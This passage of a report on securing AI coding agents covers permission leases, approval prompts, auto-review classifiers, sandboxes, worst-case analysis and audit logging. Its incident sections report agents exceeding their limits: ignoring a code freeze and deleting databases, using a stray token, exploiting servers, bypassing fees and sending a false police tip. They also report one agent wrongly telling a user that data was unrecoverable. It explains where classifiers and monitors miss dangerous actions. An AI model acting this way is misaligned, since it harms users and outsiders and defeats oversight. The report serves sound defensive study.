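In the example by Parkinson and colleagues, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The task is the earlier build repair, in a public repository. The agent's baseline already exposes it to text from strangers, so *s* is 1.5, and reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository brings the session closer to the forbidden combination and raises *s* to 3. Reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

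The careful agent reads for six minutes, then asks for write access and returns both permissions six minutes later. Because it made a second request, *h* for the write permission is about 1.22, so the price is about 14 units a minute. It could instead request both permissions at the start and keep them for the full 20 minutes.

| | Read first, then write | Both for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 6 minutes × 1.5 = 9 | – |
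| Reading and writing | 6 minutes × 14 = 84 | 20 minutes × 12 = 240 |
| Total cost | 93 units | 240 units |
| Budget left, after refills | About 546 | 460 |

An agent that requested both permissions at once but returned them after 12 minutes would accumulate 144 units. Returning the permissions early therefore accounts for 96 units of the saving, and waiting to request write access accounts for the other 51 or so.

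The budget is less effective against an attack. In the simulated theft described earlier, the ceiling, rather than the budget, kept the agent from publishing private code. The budget stopped the agent from adding a ninth repository once the price had reached 49.3 units a minute. When the budget later ran out, the issuer withdrew access to the other eight. By then the agent had held access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, while Cloudflare's attacker needed just over three. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure, not harm, and recommend the ceiling or approval for each use where misuse would be irreversible.

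Nobody has tested the proposal on a working agent. The prices are illustrative, and a model might ignore them or spend so little that it fails the task. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. The ceiling and the limits on exposure apply however the model behaves, but only if every route to a resource goes through the issuer, so one static key forgotten in a configuration file would bypass the whole system.

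The scheme has a sensible way to reduce friction over time. If an agent keeps leasing the same permission, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. It also suggests removing baseline permissions that go unused. The owner still has to review these suggestions, because a series of reasonable additions can recreate the broad grant that the scheme was meant to replace.

### Ninety days compared with thirty minutes

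One way to compare credential lifetimes is to count authority-hours, the number of permissions an agent holds multiplied by the hours it holds them. The following illustrative figures assume that an agent needs to write to one repository twice every working day, for up to half an hour each time.

| | 90-day token | 30-minute leases |
|---|---|---|
| Authority-hours for one repository over 90 days | 2,160 | About 64 |
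| The same, if the token covers 50 repositories | 108,000 | About 64 |
| Average time left when a thief copies a live credential | 45 days | 15 minutes |

For one repository, leases reduce total authority-hours by a factor of about 34. Narrowing the grant from 50 repositories to one reduces them by a further factor of 50, so in this example scope matters more than time. Authority-hours measure exposure, not the probability of harm. The comparison assumes a thief cannot renew the lease. If the agent's computer holds a refresh token that works for 90 days, a thief who copies it gains much the same access as with the 90-day token.

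Short leases cause the most trouble for long unattended jobs. A database migration that loses access after 30 minutes may stop halfway, with some records in the old format and some in the new. A job that starts at 3 a.m. has nobody to approve a renewal. An agent waiting for a colleague's reply may lose access before the reply arrives, and an outage at the credential issuer can stop every agent in the company at once. Tabata, in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), considers refresh tokens particularly important for agents because agents may keep working long after the user has left.

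Automatic renewal solves most of these problems but restores some of the risk, because an attacker who controls the agent also gets the renewals. It is still safer than a 90-day token if the renewals stop when the job ends and an administrator can block the next one. For a migration that takes all night, the operator could instead issue a single eight-hour credential for the database being migrated, without the right to delete it. The job could then finish without interruption, and anyone who copied the credential could use it for at most eight hours.

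## Approval prompts, automatic approval and sandboxes

Narrow permissions and short leases limit an agent before it starts work, but a useful agent usually still has enough access to do harm. A platform can still stop a particular action by requiring a person's approval, letting rules or a second model decide whether to allow it, or running the agent in a sandbox where the action is impossible.

### One risky command

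Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

With an approval prompt, the harness shows the command and waits for the user to approve it. The user has to notice that the command affects the shared server, which is easy to miss after approving thirty harmless ones in a row.

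With automatic approval, the harness first looks for a rule that covers the command. If it finds none, a second model, called a classifier, compares the command with the user's request. Anthropic says its classifier would block this command because the request was vague and the deletion cannot be undone. The agent then receives the reason and can ask the user what they meant.

In a sandbox without network access, the command fails because it cannot reach the server, so nobody has to recognise the danger. But the developer probably wants the agent to upload its own work to the same server. Once the sandbox allows that connection, the deletion can also get through unless something checks what the agent sends. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a check in the web version of Claude Code, where a program outside the sandbox holds the GitHub credential and confirms that the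 agent is pushing only to the branch set for the task.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, so these figures do not show that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous request and a user who catches none can have approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart.

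Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. So users do push back, but they have more reason to disagree with a plan, which involves choosing an approach, than with a request to run the tests.

An experiment in the same post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

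The testers were not working on their own code, so developers who are may be more careful. The fall during sessions suggests fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic used the result to justify changing its product's default.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, also found careless approval: 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have explained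 it if heavy users hear of more incidents and also approve more casually.

In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) therefore warns platform makers not to treat repeated approval as proof that a user wants the same decision in future.

### More informative prompts

Approval prompts often give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing what it does.

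*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts help. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four prompt designs. Some of the harmful requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but it has built the report from raw invoices that the user said not to share.

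| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

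People clearly approved fewer harmful requests when they had more information, but the summary's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. Even with the summary, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, although they had only 12 decisions to make and no other work to do. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes of a developer's day.

A better prompt is therefore practical only if the platform shows it rarely. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated user fatigue and found that showing fewer prompts helps only if the platform keeps the ones that matter. That result depends on assumptions about how people tire, but it is consistent with the tester study.

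### How automatic approval works

Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, with a few exceptions. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. Without this information, though, the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

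Cursor's classifier can read project files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain that whether a command to run a script is safe can depend on the script's contents. Reading files gives the classifier more information, but also exposes it to text that a stranger may have written.

When either classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives an explanation and looks for a safer alternative without interrupting the user. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

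The classifier also applies limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It reads them from the conversation each time it checks an action, so a limit can be lost when the harness summarises a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

### Missed and wrongly blocked actions

Claude Code's classifier originally worked in two stages. A quick check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check with written reasoning reduced this to 0.4%. The slower check also let through some dangerous actions that the quick one had caught.

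Published miss rates vary widely with the test. An action is "overeager" when an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Product | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Commands from the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
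| Codex | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

The Codex figures come from Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an OpenAI post. The 17% figure is the most realistic because it is based on actions from real sessions, but there were only 52 of these actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

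The classifier can perform much worse when requests are ambiguous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an early stress test in which the classifier missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Neither this figure nor the low rates on artificial attacks is an estimate for ordinary work.

The July 2026 test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded also provides little evidence of the classifier's effect, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all attacks without it (only 0.09% succeeded on average). Anthropic reports a clearer effect in Codex, where the attack success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

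The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have reduced the misses to 110, but would also have brought back every approval prompt. A careful expert would catch more of them than these testers did, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

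### How small miss rates add up

If a reviewer misses a share *m* of risky actions, the probability that at least one of *n* risky actions gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*.

| Miss rate | 1 risky action | 10 risky actions | 100 risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |
| 5.7% | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 17% | 17% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that misses are independent, so one miss makes the next neither more nor less likely. But a classifier that misjudges one command will probably misjudge similar ones. Misses then cluster, so more sessions have none, but a session with one is likely to have several. The average number of misses is still *n* × *m*. An attacker who learns from each refusal also breaks the assumption and can succeed more often than the table suggests.

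Only risky actions count towards *n*, and they seem to be uncommon. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. If all seven were dangerous and the reviewer caught 90.3% of such requests, as it did in the overeagerness test, it missed about 0.75 dangerous requests, or one for every 13,000 actions. That may be acceptable for one developer, but a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would miss seven or eight daily. The estimate leaves out any harm done inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

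### How sandboxes limit files, networks and processes

OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what an agent can do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask to exceed those limits. The operating system enforces the sandbox, so the limits hold even if untrusted text has misled the model.

A typical sandbox for a coding agent has three kinds of limit:

- **Files:** The agent can change files in the project folder but not elsewhere. Codex also makes some settings folders inside the project read-only. NVIDIA's security testers consider protection for configuration files essential, because such files can control hooks, skills and MCP servers.
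- **Network:** The agent has no connection, or can reach only approved addresses. In Claude Code's sandbox, all traffic goes through a separate program that checks the destination and asks the user about new ones.
- **Processes:** Any program that the agent's command starts is under the same limits, so a test script cannot do more than the command that launched it.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Without a network limit, a compromised agent could send out any secret file it can read. Without a file limit, it could change system files, escape the sandbox and gain network access.

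Vendors report that sandboxes reduce interruptions. Anthropic measured 84% fewer permission prompts with sandboxing in its internal use of Claude Code. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures measure different things, and neither post describes a controlled comparison, so the reductions may partly reflect differences in the work people do with and without a sandbox.

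### What a sandbox cannot stop

A sandbox cannot check whether an action is what the user wants. If it allows an agent to send email through a mail service, it will let through the wrong attachment as well as the right one. The same applies to a database the agent may edit or a code host it may publish to. Anthropic's documentation warns that any set-up with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes led the company to revise its designs.

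A sandbox may also cover only part of the agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, but file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the user's computer. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine confines those too, but takes more work to set up. Remote services are still outside the container or virtual machine, so their protection depends on the permissions of the agent's credentials or on a check of each request.

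The agent can also damage anything inside the sandbox. Developers can recover most project files from version control if they have committed their work and the agent cannot alter the commit history.

### Current defaults

Three widely used coding agents have quite different default settings. The entries for Claude Code and Cursor are based on their documentation as of late November 2026, and those for Codex are based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May.

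| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews riskier actions | A classifier | The user | A classifier |
| Sandbox | Optional, for shell commands | On | On for shell commands that can run in it |
| Network access in the sandbox | None until the classifier approves an address for a command | None | A list of common development sites |
| Mode that skips the checks | bypassPermissions | Full access, or "yolo" | Run Everything |

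Claude Code's default mode applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. When a script runs Claude Code unattended, it starts in manual mode, where the harness denies any action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for that approval. A project's settings file cannot turn on automatic approval or bypass mode, so a project downloaded from a stranger can't loosen the user's checks this way.

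Codex has become stricter since May. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that by the end of August OpenAI had removed a popular shortcut for running Codex without approval prompts and changed the Linux and Windows sandboxes to block access to forbidden paths that they had previously allowed.

According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, automatic review became the recommended default on 29 May 2026, a week after Cursor withdrew "Ask Every Time" for new users. Anyone can still get that behaviour by leaving the list of approved actions empty. Some existing users unintentionally switched all their later work to automatic review because the approval prompt had a box for this that was already ticked. In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, Cursor's staff conceded that the box did not make consent clear enough.

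Zed, another code editor, relies on a sandbox by default. Its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools cannot make network requests or write outside the project.

### Whether strict defaults lead users to bypass them

A strict default doesn't protect users who turn it off. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant approval requests lead users to choose full access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

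Anthropic's usage data fit this argument. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. But these figures do not show that prompts caused the behaviour. The 62% includes people who chose that option only once, and some of the bypass sessions may run inside a container that limits the damage. OpenAI recommends using a container this way for Codex where Codex's own sandbox cannot run.

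The usual reply is that a platform can prompt users less often without giving up protection if it enforces a boundary and prompts only for actions that cross it. Both the 84% reduction in prompts and OpenAI's snapshot support this. In the snapshot, manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions, but with the sandbox and automatic reviewer there were only three.

But sandboxes cause friction too. Ordinary build and test commands often need unexpected access. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. When Cursor introduced its sandbox, agents kept retrying blocked commands. They recovered much better after Cursor changed the error messages to show which restriction had blocked the command and sometimes suggest asking for more access.

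An employer can also remove the bypass option. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in a sandbox. It allows connections to the network destinations staff are expected to need and requires approval when the agent tries an unfamiliar one. Someone has to keep the list of allowed destinations up to date, or staff will again have to answer prompts for routine work.

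## How design choices set the worst an agent can do

Approval prompts, classifiers and sandboxes all let some harmful actions through, so an agent's operator also needs to know how bad a single failure could be. That depends mostly on what the platform lets the agent do, and the operator can work it out in advance.

### Finding the worst case

The method has three steps:

1. List the agent's effective authority, including what it could do with any credentials it might find.
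2. Cross out whatever an enforced boundary or an independent gate blocks. A gate is independent if it works regardless of what the model outputs. A token that lacks a permission qualifies, but an instruction in the prompt does not.
3. Rank what is left by reach (how many people or systems it affects), speed (how much happens before someone can step in) and whether anyone can undo it.

Whoever writes the list should assume that the agent might attempt anything on it. Parkinson and colleagues make this assumption in their proposal, treating the model, everything in its context and its tool servers as potentially hostile. They trust only the program that issues credentials, the outside services' own permission checks and a few protected records.

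Some checks make an action less likely but still possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts by models to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Actions checked only by a classifier or a human reviewer should stay on the list of possible actions, with a note that they are less likely.

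### One coding agent, two set-ups

Suppose a small online shop uses a coding agent to fix bugs. The shop has a live system for customers and a test system with invented data, both at the same hosting company.

In the broad set-up, the agent runs on a developer's laptop without a sandbox, and its hosting key covers the live system, the test system and the backups. In the narrow set-up, the agent runs in a sandbox, and its key covers only the test system, where the shop has capped spending at $100 a month. In both set-ups, the agent cannot release code without review, because the code host blocks each release until a second developer approves it, and the agent cannot change that rule.

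| What the agent could do | Who is affected | Speed | Can the shop undo it? | Broad set-up | Narrow set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the live database and its backups | Every customer | Seconds | No | Possible | Blocked |
| Send customer records to a stranger | Every customer | Minutes | No | Possible | Blocked |
| Rent expensive servers | The shop | Hours | It can stop them but may still have to pay | Possible | Up to $100 a month |
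| Delete the developer's files | One developer | Seconds | Only files with a backup | Possible | Project folder only |
| Delete the test database | The developers | Seconds | Yes, a script rebuilds it | Possible | Possible |

Limiting the hosting key to the test system prevents more harm than any other single change, because it blocks both irreversible actions that affect every customer. Only adding the sandbox would protect the developer's files, but the agent could still delete the live database because it needs to reach the hosting company to do its job. Only moving the backups to a separate account would make the deletion recoverable but would not stop the agent from leaking customer records.

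This result assumes that the laptop holds no other credential for the live system. If the developer's own login is saved in a file the agent can read, limiting the agent's key achieves little. The change also prevents the agent from investigating faults that appear only with real customer data, so a developer has to reproduce them in the test system or fix them by hand.

### Why good average behaviour is not enough

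*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each incident, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. However rare such incidents are, how far the damage can spread depends on the agent's connections and credentials.

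Averages also combine very different conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The two rates come from different models and tasks, so neither predicts how often an ordinary coding agent will misbehave. Averages are even less useful against an attacker, who looks for the rare input that makes the agent fail.

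### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked when he tried it.

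Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Until then, the freeze had existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could ignore it.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar loss in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem while working in the test system. The agent found a token for the hosting company Railway in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

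The token, which PocketOS had created to manage web domains, also allowed deletion. Someone using the worst-case method would have found this only by searching the agent's environment for credentials, rather than listing the ones the agent was meant to use. Railway later recovered the data and added a delay to the type of deletion request the agent had used.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

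OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data.

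OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

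The agent used no credential, so an operator who listed only its keys and tools would have missed this risk. An agent with open internet access can exploit any flaw it finds on any public server, and nobody can list all those flaws in advance. The operator can limit such harm by restricting which addresses the agent can reach.

### Anthropic's website cases

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed four kinds of unintended action on real websites. Claude had exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

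The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

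Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site never forwarded the tip to the police. The department still called the delay unacceptable.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview needed an analysis tool on a university's server but could not get it to work. It found a script there that would return any file, used the script to get the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee.

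### The cases compared

| | Replit | PocketOS | Medicare portal | Police tip | Anthropic's other website cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build an application | Routine work in the test system | Research medical spending | Invent and perform tasks on random web pages | Mostly web research and data analysis |
| Tools | Database commands | Requests to the hosting company | Web access | Web access | Web access |
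| Credential | The platform's own access to the database | A token from an unrelated file | None | None | None, or tokens found on the sites |
| Missing gate | A separate live database | A narrower token and a delay before deletion | A limit on which sites it could reach | A block on submitting forms | A limit on which sites and functions it could use |
| Damage | Live records deleted | Live database and backups deleted | Non-public files read and a test file written | A false statement in police records | Commands run on outside servers and restricted data obtained |
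| Reversible? | Yes, by rollback | Yes, with the hosting company's help | The file yes, the reading no | Yes, police can disregard it | Partly, since data already obtained stays known |
| Noticed | Within about a day | The same day | Within 54 days | After 72 days | During a review that began in July |
| Reported | By the user, within days | By the user, within days | After 83 days | After 81 or 82 days | By 9 October |

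Users noticed the deletions quickly because their data had disappeared. In the Medicare and police cases, the harm fell on outsiders who had no reason to suspect an AI agent and found out only when the developer told them. At least one outsider did notice Claude's behaviour. The operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, reported it, although Anthropic had already found it internally, according to Park (2026), which summarises Anthropic's report in Korean for the developer forum PyTorchKR.

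### What the design allowed and what the model chose

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that after an agent deletes a live database, investigators need to know which command ran, which safeguard checked it and whether a person approved it. The answers help separate the platform's part in the harm from the model's.

Replit's design gave the agent access to live data, and the model ignored the freeze. At PocketOS, the token was too powerful and the backups were stored beside the data, but the model also looked for another credential and deleted something without checking what it was. In the Australian case, OpenAI had given open internet access to an agent with reduced safeguards, and the portal had a flaw, but the model also kept going after other attempts had failed.

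Anthropic calls most of its cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. For the police tip, however, Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. Whatever the reason, a block on submitting forms would have stopped the tip.

According to Park, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures where test tasks did not state the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary. But real users give agents vague tasks every day, so a platform cannot rely on precise wording. Anthropic is also changing its training, though it acknowledges that training alone is not enough for now.

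Restricting the agent's access also has a drawback. Park says that tests of web research usually run on the live internet because a realistic copy is hard to build, and that developers must run them the same way to compare their models with others. Anthropic has nevertheless switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has moved some public tests offline and stopped running others.

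### Limiting the loss after a wrong action

A platform can also limit the damage from a wrong action. The simplest way is to keep **backups the agent cannot reach**, in a separate account whose credential it never holds. The storage can block deletion of any copy for a fixed period, such as 30 days. If the agent destroys data, the operator loses only the changes made since the last backup, which could be a day's orders if backups run nightly. More frequent backups need more storage, and copies that nobody can delete make it harder to honour a customer's request to erase personal data. The operator should also practise restoring from the backups, since Replit's agent was wrong about whether a restore was possible.

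With **staged changes**, the agent works on a copy, and the platform shows the effect before anyone applies the change to the live system. A person who might approve an unfamiliar database command would probably stop at "this will delete 48,000 customer records". The platform can also apply a large change to 1% of records first and wait for errors. Staging slows urgent repairs, and someone has to keep the copy similar enough to the live system for the test to be reliable.

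**Delayed deletion** hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, often days or weeks. People can recover from a mistake even if they notice it late. However, the operator pays to store data it no longer wants, and sensitive data stays longer than it should. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or erase the hidden data early.

**Rate limits** restrict how much an agent can do per minute. The most it can damage is

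maximum loss = permitted rate × time until someone stops it

An agent limited to deleting 10 records a minute can delete at most 150 if someone stops it after 15 minutes. If nobody notices for 54 days, it can delete up to 777,600, so the limit needs an alert as well. The limit would also make a legitimate clean-up of 100,000 old records take about a week.

**Spending limits** work in a similar way for rented servers and paid services. They can stop a useful job halfway, and a cap on the company's whole account could take its live website offline, so it is safer to give the agent its own account with its own cap. Some services report charges hours late, so the final bill can exceed the limit.

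The lease system described earlier charges an agent for the time it holds a permission, whereas a **budget for irreversible effects** charges it for what it does. Parkinson and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal called the Irreversibility Budget, which measures each effect by the loss that would remain after any recovery (the residual loss). The agent has an allowance for each period, and once that is used up, further actions need an exception.

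Suppose an agent has 100 points to use each day. Deleting a backed-up file uses none, emailing a customer uses 5, and deleting a database without a backup uses 10,000. The agent could edit and delete backed-up files all day, but it could send only 20 emails and could not delete the database unless it was granted an exception. Someone has to set these point values, and setting one too high will hold up ordinary work. An email containing the whole customer list would use only 5 points unless the system examined what the agent was sending.

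Backups and delayed deletion don't prevent data theft. A platform can hold outgoing messages for a few minutes so that the user can cancel them, but this slows every conversation and helps only if someone is watching. Denying the agent access to private data is a more dependable protection.

### What published incidents cannot show

Published cases show that a type of failure can happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of comparable tasks in which nothing went wrong, which almost nobody publishes. The public AI Incident Database has an entry on the Medicare breach, but it also covers different kinds of events, such as a phishing campaign that was only "purportedly" enhanced by AI, so adding up its entries would not give the risk of running an agent.

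The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company looks for them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its review of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs, which included a fourth incident, in August while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity. A company that keeps no transcripts would have found none of the four incidents, so its record would look better than Anthropic's.

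Which incidents become public also depends on how newsworthy they are and whether companies disclose them. A false tip that went into a spam folder received international coverage because it involved a murder and the police, but a business that restores a deleted database from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Bot Mutiny also describes a security test in May 2026 in which Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached the company.

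The company whose agent caused the harm is often the main source on how serious it was. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, which is reassuring only to the extent that its transcripts and the portal's logs would have shown such access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government found the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, which matches OpenAI's account.

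## What agent platforms record and who can be identified from it

Anthropic found its website cases by searching transcripts it had kept, but a transcript does not show what happened inside the tool or the outside service.

### One customer record in four logs

Suppose a support worker asks an agent why customer 4411 received two bills. The agent calls the get_customer tool on an MCP server, which fetches the record from a customer database that another firm hosts. This lookup can leave traces in four places.

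| Record | What it can show | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The worker's request, what the agent read, and the call with its result | The reason the agent read the record |
| Platform's audit log | Which user and session made the call, and whether a person or a rule approved it | Who was signed in and who allowed the read |
| Tool server's log | Which version of the tool ran and what query it sent | Signs that a faulty or altered tool fetched more than the agent asked for |
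| Outside service's log | Which account read which records, when and from which address | Evidence that does not depend on the agent's own platform |

OpenAI observes that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a program starting or a file changing. Investigators need the transcript to work out why the agent did it and what the user wanted.

If the four records share no identifier, investigators have to match entries by time. Suppose 200 agents use the same database account and together make 10 requests a second. If the transcript's clock and the database log's clock can differ by up to two seconds either way, one call in the transcript could match about 40 entries in the database's log. The customer number narrows the matches only if both logs include it.

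### How OpenTelemetry links the records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for exporting records of what a program does. Besides counts and individual events, it defines traces, which follow one request through several programs. A trace consists of spans, each of which describes one step, including its duration and the step that caused it. All spans in a trace carry the same trace ID.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Claude Code describes how this works in practice. If the support worker used Claude Code, the trace would build up as follows:

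1. An "interaction" span starts when the worker submits the request.
2. Below it, a span for each request to the model gives the model's name, the duration and the amount of text.
3. Another span covers the call to get_customer. Two spans below that one separate the time spent waiting for permission from the time the tool took to run.
4. Claude Code sends the trace ID to the remote MCP server in a header called traceparent. A server that supports tracing can then record its own work under the same ID.

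The database's log contains the ID only if the MCP server forwards it and the database records it. Tracing in Claude Code is in beta and off by default. If a company routes its model requests through its own proxy, Claude Code leaves out the header unless an administrator turns it on, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise.

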